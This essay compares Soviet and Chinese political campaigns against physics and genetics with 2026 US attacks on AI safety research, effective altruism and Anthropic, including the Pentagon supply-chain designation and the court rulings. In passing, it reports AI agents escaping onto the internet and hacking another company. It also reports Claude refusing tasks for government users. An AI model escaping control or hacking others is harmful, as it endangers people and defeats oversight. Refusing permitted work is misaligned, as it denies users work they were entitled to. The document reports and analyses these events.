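After the session against genetics in August 1948, Soviet physicists had reason to expect a similar one against physics. Officials began preparing a national conference of physicists, and the organising committee met 42 times between December and March. Physicists at Moscow University, few of whom worked on the atomic project, accused leading members of the Academy of Sciences of philosophical idealism and of kowtowing to the West. The conference was to open on 21 March 1949, but the authorities called it off a few days before.

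The usual explanation is that the atomic bomb saved physics. In one version, Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the bomb project, suggested to its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, that relativity and quantum mechanics should be purged. Kurchatov answered that the bomb's design depended on both. Beria told Stalin, who cancelled the session. Kowalski posted this version to a mailing list after getting it from the academician Kruglyakov, who remembered hearing it from Kurchatov's deputy, Igor Golovin. David Holloway reports similar recollections in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), including a remark attributed to Stalin that the physicists should be left in peace because "we can always shoot them later".

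People passed on these memories long afterwards, and no known order from March 1949 confirms them. The timing does fit, as the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August and Beria would hardly have wanted his physicists on trial in the spring. An episode from 1952 also makes the story more credible. The philosopher Alexander Maksimov attacked "reactionary Einsteinianism" in a naval newspaper, and the physicist Vladimir Fock had difficulty publishing his reply. A group of physicists that included weapons scientists sent Beria a written appeal for help, and the main Soviet philosophy journal printed Fock's article early in 1953.

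However, the preparations, which Alexei Kojevnikov and Ethan Pollock (*Stalin and the Soviet Science Wars*, 2006) have both examined closely, suggest another reason for the cancellation. The two camps quarrelled repeatedly in the committee's sessions, and neither emerged as a clear winner for the leadership to endorse. Physics had no equivalent of Trofim Lysenko, whom Stalin had backed before the genetics session opened. Most of the university physicists also used quantum mechanics, and argued mainly about its interpretation and about who had been servile to foreigners. The conference would therefore have been more likely to remove some physicists from their posts than to abolish the theory.

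Kurchatov's reply, if he made it, was somewhat exaggerated. Engineers can measure the energy released by splitting a uranium nucleus without deriving it from relativity, although they could not have understood the nucleus without quantum mechanics. Beria was in no position to check Kurchatov's claim. The bomb probably helped physicists in 1949, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that it was the only reason the conference never met.

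Being able to help build the atomic bomb did not protect every physicist. Pyotr Kapitsa, who ran a leading physics institute in Moscow, got the theorist Lev Landau released from prison in 1939 by vouching for him personally and arguing that he needed Landau to explain the behaviour of liquid helium. Kapitsa lost his own institute in 1946, after clashing with Beria over how to run the atomic project.

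### How genetics recovered

Criticism of Lysenko returned to print at the end of 1952, in the Soviet *Botanical Journal*, and continued after Stalin's death in March 1953. *After the Fall of Lyssenko*, a Western commentary on these articles, interpreted them as a coordinated attack that would end in his official disavowal. This prediction was premature, because the new leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also supported Lysenko.

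On 11 October 1955 a large group of scientists sent the party leadership a 21-page memorandum on the state of Soviet biology. About 300 people eventually signed it or related letters, and prominent physicists, including Landau, Kapitsa, Igor Tamm and Andrei Sakharov, sent their own letter in support. *Letter of Three Hundred* credits the memorandum with contributing to Lysenko's 1956 resignation as president of the agricultural academy. *Letter* (1956), a further appeal to the leadership that April, objected to Lysenko and his followers' contempt for physical and mathematical methods in biology, which gave physicists and mathematicians their own interest in the dispute. But Khrushchev disliked the campaign, and Lysenko regained the presidency for a time in 1961.

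In the meantime, physicists gave geneticists places to speak and work. In February 1956 Kapitsa, back in charge of his institute, held a seminar at which Tamm explained the structure of DNA and the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky spoke about mutations. Two years later Kurchatov's Institute of Atomic Energy opened a radiobiological department that employed geneticists. Officials could see why a nuclear programme needed such research, since radiation causes mutations, and Lysenko had no authority over these institutes. Once cybernetics was respectable again, other geneticists worked under its name. A laboratory inside a weapons institute could keep research going, but it could not teach the country's biology students, most of whom still learned Lysenko's doctrine.

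In June 1964 the Academy of Sciences voted on new members by secret ballot. The Academy's biologists had already approved Nikolai Nuzhdin, a close associate of Lysenko, as a candidate for full membership. The biochemist Vladimir Engelhardt spoke against him, followed by Tamm and Sakharov, who held Nuzhdin and Lysenko responsible for the backwardness of Soviet biology and the persecution of real scientists. More than a hundred members voted against Nuzhdin and about two dozen for him. Khrushchev was furious and threatened the Academy, but in October his colleagues removed him from power, mostly for reasons unrelated to biology.

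Lysenko lost his directorship of the Institute of Genetics early in 1965, and a commission that inspected his experimental farm found that its records did not support his claims. Genetics returned to the curriculum, but public criticism of what had happened, particularly to human genetics, remained forbidden until around 1990. The biologist Zhores Medvedev, who circulated an underground account of Lysenko's rise, had to publish it abroad. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* describes how the state confined him in a psychiatric hospital and later exiled him while he was visiting London.

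### The Qingdao symposium of 1956

China had adopted Lysenko's doctrine from the Soviet Union in the early 1950s and largely stopped teaching Mendel's genetics. The population geneticist Li Jingjun left the country in 1950 because of it. In May 1956 Lu Dingyi, the Communist Party's propaganda chief, announced a policy of letting "a hundred schools of thought contend". He said natural science has no class character and that it was wrong to label Mendel's genetics capitalist and Michurin's socialist. His position was close to Merton's universalism, though he was announcing it as party policy.

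In August 1956 the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Ministry of Higher Education brought supporters of Lysenko and of Mendelian genetics together in the coastal city of Qingdao for about two weeks. The organisers did not declare either side right. Geneticists could teach and do research again, including Tan Jiazhen, who had trained in Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory in California, and Lysenko's followers kept their positions. But the party could easily withdraw this permission. In 1957 it punished many of the intellectuals who had accepted its invitation to speak freely, and the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, halted most research in genetics.

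### Comparing what protected them

The table sets the main cases beside four possible explanations.

| Case | Useful to the state? | Were colleagues united? | Theory separated from authors or label? | New ruler? | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German mathematics, 1934 | Not yet an important argument | Largely, against Bieberbach's faction | No | No | Concessions to the regime; later, the expulsion of Jewish members |
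| German physics, 1936–42 | Yes, for aircraft and weapons | Mostly | Yes | No | Einstein's name; antisemitic arguments |
| Soviet physics, 1949 | Yes, for the bomb | No | Partly | No | Weapons work; continued ideological attacks |
| Soviet computing, early 1950s | Yes, for the bomb and missiles | Mostly | Yes, from cybernetics | No | Uses in biology and economics |
| Soviet genetics, 1948–65 | Yes, but officials believed Lysenko | Increasingly | Partly, in physics institutes | Twice | Most teaching for some 16 years |
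| Chinese genetics, 1956 | Possibly, for farming | No | Class labels removed | No | Dependence on the party's permission |

Agreement among colleagues helped most when their institution controlled the decision. The mathematicians could reject new statutes at Pyrmont, and the academicians could reject Nuzhdin in a secret ballot. Most German physics professors supported Heisenberg, but they did not control appointments. Most leading Soviet biologists opposed Lysenko in 1948, but Stalin made the decision. Soviet physics survived in 1949 even though its physicists were badly divided.

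Separating a theory from its authors protected it when those in power did not care much about the theory itself. Himmler could accept relativity without Einstein, and Soviet officials could accept computers without cybernetics. Geneticists could not save their subject by dropping the names of Mendel and Morgan, because Stalin believed that organisms inherit acquired characteristics and any version of genetics contradicted that belief.

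This also explains why a change of ruler mattered so much to genetics. According to *Lysenkoism in Biology*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, even Yuri Zhdanov, the head of the party's science section, could not protect the field in 1948 after Lysenko complained to Stalin of persecution and offered to resign. Cybernetics recovered within about two years of Stalin's death because no successor was attached to the campaign against it. Genetics did not recover until a second leader fell. But the other cases show that a field can survive, or even recover, under the same ruler if he has no fixed view of it or changes policy for his own reasons.

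### Why usefulness did not save genetics

Physics survived in the Soviet Union partly because physicists had no competitor who promised Stalin a bomb without quantum mechanics. Geneticists had to compete with Lysenko, who promised quicker results in agriculture without genes. Usefulness alone cannot explain why physics survived, because genetics was useful to agriculture, which mattered to the Soviet state at least as much as physics did.

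Officials also found it much harder to judge results in farming. Beria could tell immediately whether a bomb worked, but a harvest depends on the weather, soil and fertiliser as well as the seed, so comparing two methods takes controlled trials over several seasons. Lysenko avoided such trials, and local managers had good reason to report that government-ordered methods were working.

The successes of genetics did not reliably count in its favour. Pavel Luk'ianenko gave the state rust-resistant wheat but credited Michurin for it, so Lysenko's side got the praise. Other applications did not get far enough to win support. The geneticist Alexander Serebrovsky proposed controlling insect pests by releasing insects with rearranged chromosomes, which would mate with wild ones and leave fewer viable offspring. According to *Lysenko and the Screwworm Fly*, his proposal went unheeded in the political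 turmoil of the 1930s. From the 1950s, American scientists used a related method, releasing sterilised males, to rid the United States of the screwworm fly, a parasite that kills cattle.

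## Claims that AI safety research is un-American

Some AI safety researchers test whether a model would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and others study how to keep a system following its developers' instructions as it becomes more capable. The field is much younger than physics or genetics, and it developed alongside a single social movement, effective altruism (EA), whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good. US officials and their allies have used this connection, especially since September 2026, to present worries about AI as the product of an ideology at odds with American interests.

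### Money and staff from effective altruism

Effective altruism began with charity. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. The founders drew on a 1972 essay about famine by the philosopher Peter Singer. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that donations to the organisations it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives.

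Some members came to think that preventing human extinction mattered even more. These "longtermists" give weight to everyone who might live in the future. Suppose that extinction would prevent 10¹⁴ future lives. Lowering its probability by one in a billion would then save, on average,

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁵

or 100,000 lives. The numbers are invented, but if the future population is large enough, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs most ordinary charity. Many effective altruists concluded that advanced AI was one of the main risks of this kind.

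The movement's donors then helped pay for the field. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation through which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz donates, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, raised $124 million in its first major funding round in 2021. Townhall's *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (2026) says that Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and another prominent EA donor, led the round and that Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm later invested $500 million in Anthropic. He was the movement's best-known donor until his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

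Research groups outside the companies also have roots in effective altruism. The Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, reports that the founder of METR, which evaluates AI systems, started an effective altruism society in Exeter in 2015. It also lists Coefficient Giving and Bankman-Fried's former grant fund among the largest donors to the safety group Redwood Research. Many effective altruists also took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

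Effective altruism, however, is distinct from AI safety research. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that global health and development had for years received much more of the movement's money than AI. He added that it would be false to say "EA is AI safety", according to the AFP report, which Khaleej Times carried as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

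Anthropic's leaders also keep their distance from effective altruism (EA). *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes the company's president, Daniela Amodei, as saying in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Her brother Dario, the chief executive, has also insisted that he is not a member of the movement, but AFP describes him as a key figure in its early days. Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee and a leading proponent of EA. Torres (2026), a long-standing critic of the movement, calls the company "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. A marriage and old friendships do not settle what Anthropic's leaders think, and neither do the denials, since people can drop a name and keep the beliefs.

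### From "woke AI" to "Americanism"

The officials first used the label "woke". In 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, helped draft an executive order that targeted technology companies over "woke AI". By February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and other officials were applying the term to Anthropic, which refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. KIOS's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026) reports that AI experts say officials seem to use the term both for liberal bias in chatbots and for safety protections of any kind. Sacks has also argued that organisations with ties to EA belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", whose demands for regulation could handicap the United States against its competitors.

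The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. A customer may reasonably insist on that term and a supplier may refuse it, but officials treated Anthropic's refusal as ideological. At the end of February Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of a company's products in government contracts. He wrote that American soldiers would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Geo News' *Anthropic weighs in on Secretary Hegseth's comments*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, went further and wrote that "Anthropic hates Western Civilization", according to The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Over AI Military Dispute* (2026). Hegseth has also accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission.

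Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave a more practical reason for the designation. He told CNBC that Claude would "pollute" the supply chain because it had a "different policy preference" built in, and that soldiers could end up with ineffective weapons and body armour. According to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*, he pointed to the company's "constitution", the rules on ethics and safety that it gives Claude. Engineers could test whether Claude produces worse designs than its competitors, unlike the claim that a company hates Western civilisation, which nobody could test. A federal judge ruled for Anthropic in August. Calvert's (2026) *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, criticised officials for flimsy allegations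 and hostile posts.

Claims that AI safety research is un-American became prominent after a summer of warnings about AI. In July OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and hacked another company. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay urging companies to pace their development, and the heads of other leading laboratories supported him. President Trump called the fears a hoax, The Free Press Journal reports.

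By 15 September the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, traces the post to the account of the department's chief technology officer, Michael. The Pentagon also pledged that the United States would "NEVER be an effective-altruist country", and Hegseth called the philosophy "defective altruism". Both phrases appear in *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, an Economist leader carried by Hindustan Times. Michael told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

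Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a software company that sells to the US military, made the argument at greater length. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, an essay for The Free Press on 14 September, Sankar (2026) called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". He objected that its universal morality does not put any one country, such as the United States, first. He also compared effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and therefore a right to make others comply.

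Two days later Sankar told Fox News that the country had to choose between two visions of AI. Effective altruists wanted to build a "machine god", he said, while others wanted to use AI for "American prosperity". Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) also quotes his claim that an ideology had "taken over the minds of our researchers". He criticised this ideology without questioning the researchers' nationality.

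The following week a memo attacking EA began to circulate inside the White House. Curi and Caputo reported for Axios on 24 September that its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. AFP later called it "a White House memo", which could suggest that White House staff wrote it. Curi and Caputo quote its claims that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The memo names Dario Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network. It also lists abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but does not tie them directly to him.

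ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) attributes the charge of "globalist" ideology to the memo, but in the earlier Axios report, a source close to the administration used that word to describe Amodei.

The attacks continued after September. In November, AFP reported bitter criticism of EA from the administration. The December column in Townhall, published after Anthropic's record stock-market listing, condemned the movement mainly as inhuman and godless and said little about America.

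### Four different targets

None of these statements explicitly calls AI safety research un-American. Michael's remark about the push for AI safety and Sankar's about researchers' minds come closest. Most of the others apply the label to the research only by association, because the critics treat a movement, a company, a policy proposal and a body of research as one thing, although criticism of each requires different evidence.

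| Target | What critics say | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | It values foreigners, animals and future people above Americans | What its members believe and what they fund |
| Anthropic | It puts its own ethics above the military's needs | The contract terms and Claude's performance |
| Slowing AI development | It would help China and the largest companies | What rivals do, and what the rules cost |
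| AI safety research | It has no basis in technical reality | Experiments and records of incidents |

People combine views on these four subjects in many ways. Coxon wanted AI development to slow but accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Musk said in February that Anthropic hated Western civilisation, but supported a slower pace in September. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, wants intervention against the laboratories that pursue superintelligence but does not want to cede AI supremacy to China. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Michael himself took that position in June. A researcher who measures whether AI systems obey instructions could oppose every proposal to slow AI development.

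### The case against the movement's influence

The critics have a good argument about money. Six EA-aligned grantmakers gave out $1.25 billion in 2025, according to Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*. Much of that presumably went to causes other than AI, but a young field that relies on a few like-minded donors may adopt their assumptions about which dangers matter. This dependence could grow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which is worth more than $100 billion on paper, and Townhall expects EA to guide much of the spending.

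The same donors can support both investigators and campaigners. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation of the July hacking incident. According to the Stanford Review, two of Redwood's large donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, also support Encode AI, which helped organise an open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Amodei's essay called for outside evaluators, and groups from this network would be obvious candidates. Readers of an evaluator's report have good reason to want to know what else its donors fund.

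The Stanford Review goes further and alleges a premeditated campaign. It points out that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation. The timing suggests planning, but people who resign in protest often speak to a journalist first, and planning does not show that he was insincere. Some of the paper's other evidence is weak, such as treating an account on EA's public forum or a former flatmate as a meaningful tie. The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* makes a more substantial complaint about recruitment. It reports that EA organisations pay recent graduates to win over students, some of whom later worked in government AI safety bodies.

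Safety rules could also protect the largest companies from competition. According to The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to EA, Vice President JD Vance asked why these companies were begging for regulation and suggested that safety might be a "Trojan horse". If a testing rule cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.1 percent of it, while a start-up with $20 million would pay half. Legislators can exempt small developers, but the exemption might end just as a start-up became a serious competitor.

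The argument about China applies mainly to proposals to slow down. If American companies alone slowed down, they would lose some of their lead and gain no protection from a dangerous system built in China. Amodei's plan ends in international coordination that includes China, and the Dossier calls this unilateral disarmament. That phrase is wrong for an agreement that binds both countries, though it would be accurate if American limits came first and China never agreed to any.

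The Economist's leader, which calls the movement "admirable, but dangerous", makes a more careful version of Sankar's point about Lenin. It argues that nobody can reliably add up the interests of billions of people over centuries, and that in such calculations even a small chance of extinction outweighs the needs of people alive today. Those who trust the calculations may conclude that only they should control AI. This is a serious objection to longtermism and to giving longtermists power, but it does not show that their experiments are wrong.

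### Replies to the critics

Much of the network is visible because its members disclose it. The Stanford Review found Encode AI's backers in the group's disclosures and identified several researchers through their accounts on a public forum. Another critic of the movement, DataRepublican, had a very large amount of material to work with in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*. Disclosure is a good answer to the charge of secrecy but a poor one to the charge of dependence. The field could reduce its dependence only with money from elsewhere or checks by people outside the network.

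Nor does concern about AI require EA's ethics. Take someone who cares only about the roughly 340 million people now living in the United States. If a measure lowered the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save, on average,

340 million × 0.01 = 3.4 million

A sceptic can reasonably argue that the risk AI poses to American lives is far too small for any measure to lower it by much. That objection is about AI and is unrelated to shrimp or foreigners.

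The moral impartiality that Sankar objects to also differs from Merton's universalism, because it concerns whom to help rather than which claims to believe. A patriot can reject moral impartiality and still accept a test result from a researcher who believes in it.

Concern about AI extends well beyond the movement. Singer points out that in the 1950s Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, raised the possibility of machines taking control. On 23 July 2026 a Democratic congressman, Ted Lieu, and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, each introduced a bill on AI. The Stanford Review objects that Anthropic is among the largest sources of campaign donations to both men. Support from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI is also limited evidence of wider concern, because their companies might benefit from rules that burden smaller rivals.

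The incidents of 2026 are harder to attribute to ideology. OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had hacked another company, and on 28 September it scrapped plans to release its latest model, which had appeared too dangerous in testing. Sankar said that predictions of AI destroying humanity had "no rooting in a technical reality", and these events do not show that AI could end humanity, but they do show that researchers who study whether agents stay within their limits are working on a real problem. The researchers' funding also matters less here than it does for a forecast, because other investigators can examine what the agents did.

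Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. They may be wrong about the risk, but the result makes it hard to describe the concern as alien to ordinary Americans. Forlini adds that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign, although the summer's incidents could explain that just as well.

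### Critics who do not use the national label

Some Democrats and technologists are as hostile to effective altruism as the administration is. One Democratic donor, a technology entrepreneur who has invested in an AI company, told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous", and was just as dismissive of their claims about AI safety. On the left, The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the movement lets very rich people present their pursuit of wealth and power as noble. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* accuses it of using the cause of global poverty to attract people and then steering them towards fear of AI.

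Rao (2026) writes in the subtitle of *EA Safety* that effective altruism (EA) promises to solve AI safety and that "now we have two problems". He has known people in the movement for almost twenty years and counts some as friends. He used to find it easy to ignore, but now thinks it is too big and consequential for that.

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence gets too much attention when existing systems already urgently need governance. A safety researcher who accepted this objection could respond by working on existing systems instead.

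## US government measures that affect AI safety research

The Trump administration began removing the word "safety" from the government's AI research in March 2025, a year and a half before the Pentagon's posts about Americanism. In early 2026 it tried to exclude Anthropic, which campaigns publicly for AI safety, from all federal business. This did far more damage than removing the word. Anthropic's lawsuits have put the officials' reasons on record.

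### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

After its 2023 executive order on AI, the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The institute's task was to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines (NIST, 2024). Before Trump took office, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other companies lobbied Congress to make the institute permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. But Senator Ted Cruz, who was about to chair the Senate's commerce committee, was a vocal critic of the executive order, and JD Vance had argued that too much regulation would help only established companies.

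Trump rescinded the order in one of his first acts as president, but this did not close the institute. In February 2025 Axios and Bloomberg reported that the government was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, and Fortune (2025) called the institute "effectively done for". Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure the same month. Neither event is good evidence that officials were removing people for their views on AI safety, because the reported cuts covered all of NIST and heads of new offices often leave when the government changes.

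Outside scientists work with the institute under a cooperative research and development agreement, which NIST reissued with changes in March 2025. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a Wired report, lists the changes. NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and dropped the development of tools for authenticating content and labelling synthetic content. It now asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", and asked one working group to produce testing tools "to expand America's global AI position".

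The wording that Wired quotes does not include an instruction to avoid considering safety, although B&T, an Australian trade magazine, reported the change that way. A scientist who tested whether a model would help someone make a weapon could probably continue the work and describe it as security. Scientists who worked on labels for synthetic content had a bigger problem, because NIST had dropped the topic as well as the name for it.

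The agreement made American advantage one aim of the testing, an ordinary aim for a Commerce Department agency, and did not call any research foreign. The phrase "ideological bias" is harder to assess. It could refer to something researchers can test, such as whether a chatbot favours one party, but an official could also apply it to any finding he disliked. In April, Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive was starting to reach NIST's scientists and their partners, and that the agency had long guarded its reputation as apolitical.

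Later that year Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* compares his reasons to those of Vance, who had told a summit in Paris that regulation should foster AI rather than strangle it. That is a reasonable view for a new government to hold, and it does not call researchers' loyalty into question. The government kept the institute but dropped part of its agenda.

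### The dispute over Claude's military use

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin, who also heard the University of California case on cancelled grants, recounts how Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon began with a contract. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, the terms under which the military used Claude forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

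That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Some of Dario Amodei's reasons were technical. He told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Other reasons were political, such as his view that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. The Pentagon could have tested the technical claims itself, but tests could not settle the political ones, on which an elected government had some right to its own view.

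Hegseth thought the military should decide how to use a lawful tool and its supplier should have no veto. In January he told his department to put "any lawful use" in every AI contract, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

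Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's stance was "fundamentally incompatible with American principles" and that the Pentagon would move to a "more patriotic service". He also barred every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic. Few officials have called something un-American so explicitly, though Hegseth was describing a company's stance in a negotiation and did not mention research.

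### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth formalised the designation on 3 March under two laws. Congress passed the older one because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying that law described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". No American company had publicly received such a designation before, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

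| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018, in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data, or otherwise to "manipulate" a product |
| Reach | Pentagon contracts for national security systems | Pentagon contracts, and possibly civilian agencies after a review |
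| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Position in November 2026 | Judge set it aside and banned its use | Court upheld it, 2–1; Anthropic wants a rehearing |

Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the military would depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

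The government's lawyers put more weight on the contract. According to Newsmax, they argued that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused its terms, regardless of the company's views on AI safety, and that the restrictions left the military unsure how it could use Claude. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, makes the best case for this position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical systems creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

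### The ruling in California

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures on 26 March while the case continued. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* described a disagreement over who should decide which uses of AI are safe. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and made the block permanent.

Anthropic's main claim was that officials had punished it for speaking. Under the test Lin applied, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin found that it had not proved this. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for years without calling them a security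 risk. Hegseth first raised a security risk after the dispute became public, and acted the day after Amodei's statement.

The technical evidence also undermined Michael's memo. Once Anthropic has delivered a model for military systems, it cannot read the military's prompts, change the model or shut it off. A new version replaces the old one completely, and the Pentagon and outside companies test each version before the military uses it. In a 17 March declaration, Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates, and the government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". Lin observed that many other software suppliers could tamper with an update.

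She ruled that the designation did not fit the 2010 statute either. Congress had aimed the statute at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The law required Hegseth to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, and he had not done so. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while negotiating the contract. On 4 March, two days after the date of his memo, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

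Lin confirmed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and did not order it to use Claude. She also rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic was easier to decide, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it.

### The ruling in Washington

Anthropic had to challenge the other designation separately, in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend it while the case continued (D.C. Circuit, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

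Much of Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion depends on the word "manipulate". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court held that Anthropic had manipulated its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic argued that the definition covers only people who mean harm, because it also contains the words "sabotage" and "maliciously". The majority disagreed, holding that the law concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of motive. This is close to Michael's earlier remark that Claude would "pollute" the supply chain.

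The majority also relied on past incidents. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas cited tasks that Claude had refused to perform for government users, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas military operation. He concluded that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Lin had found similar evidence weak. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

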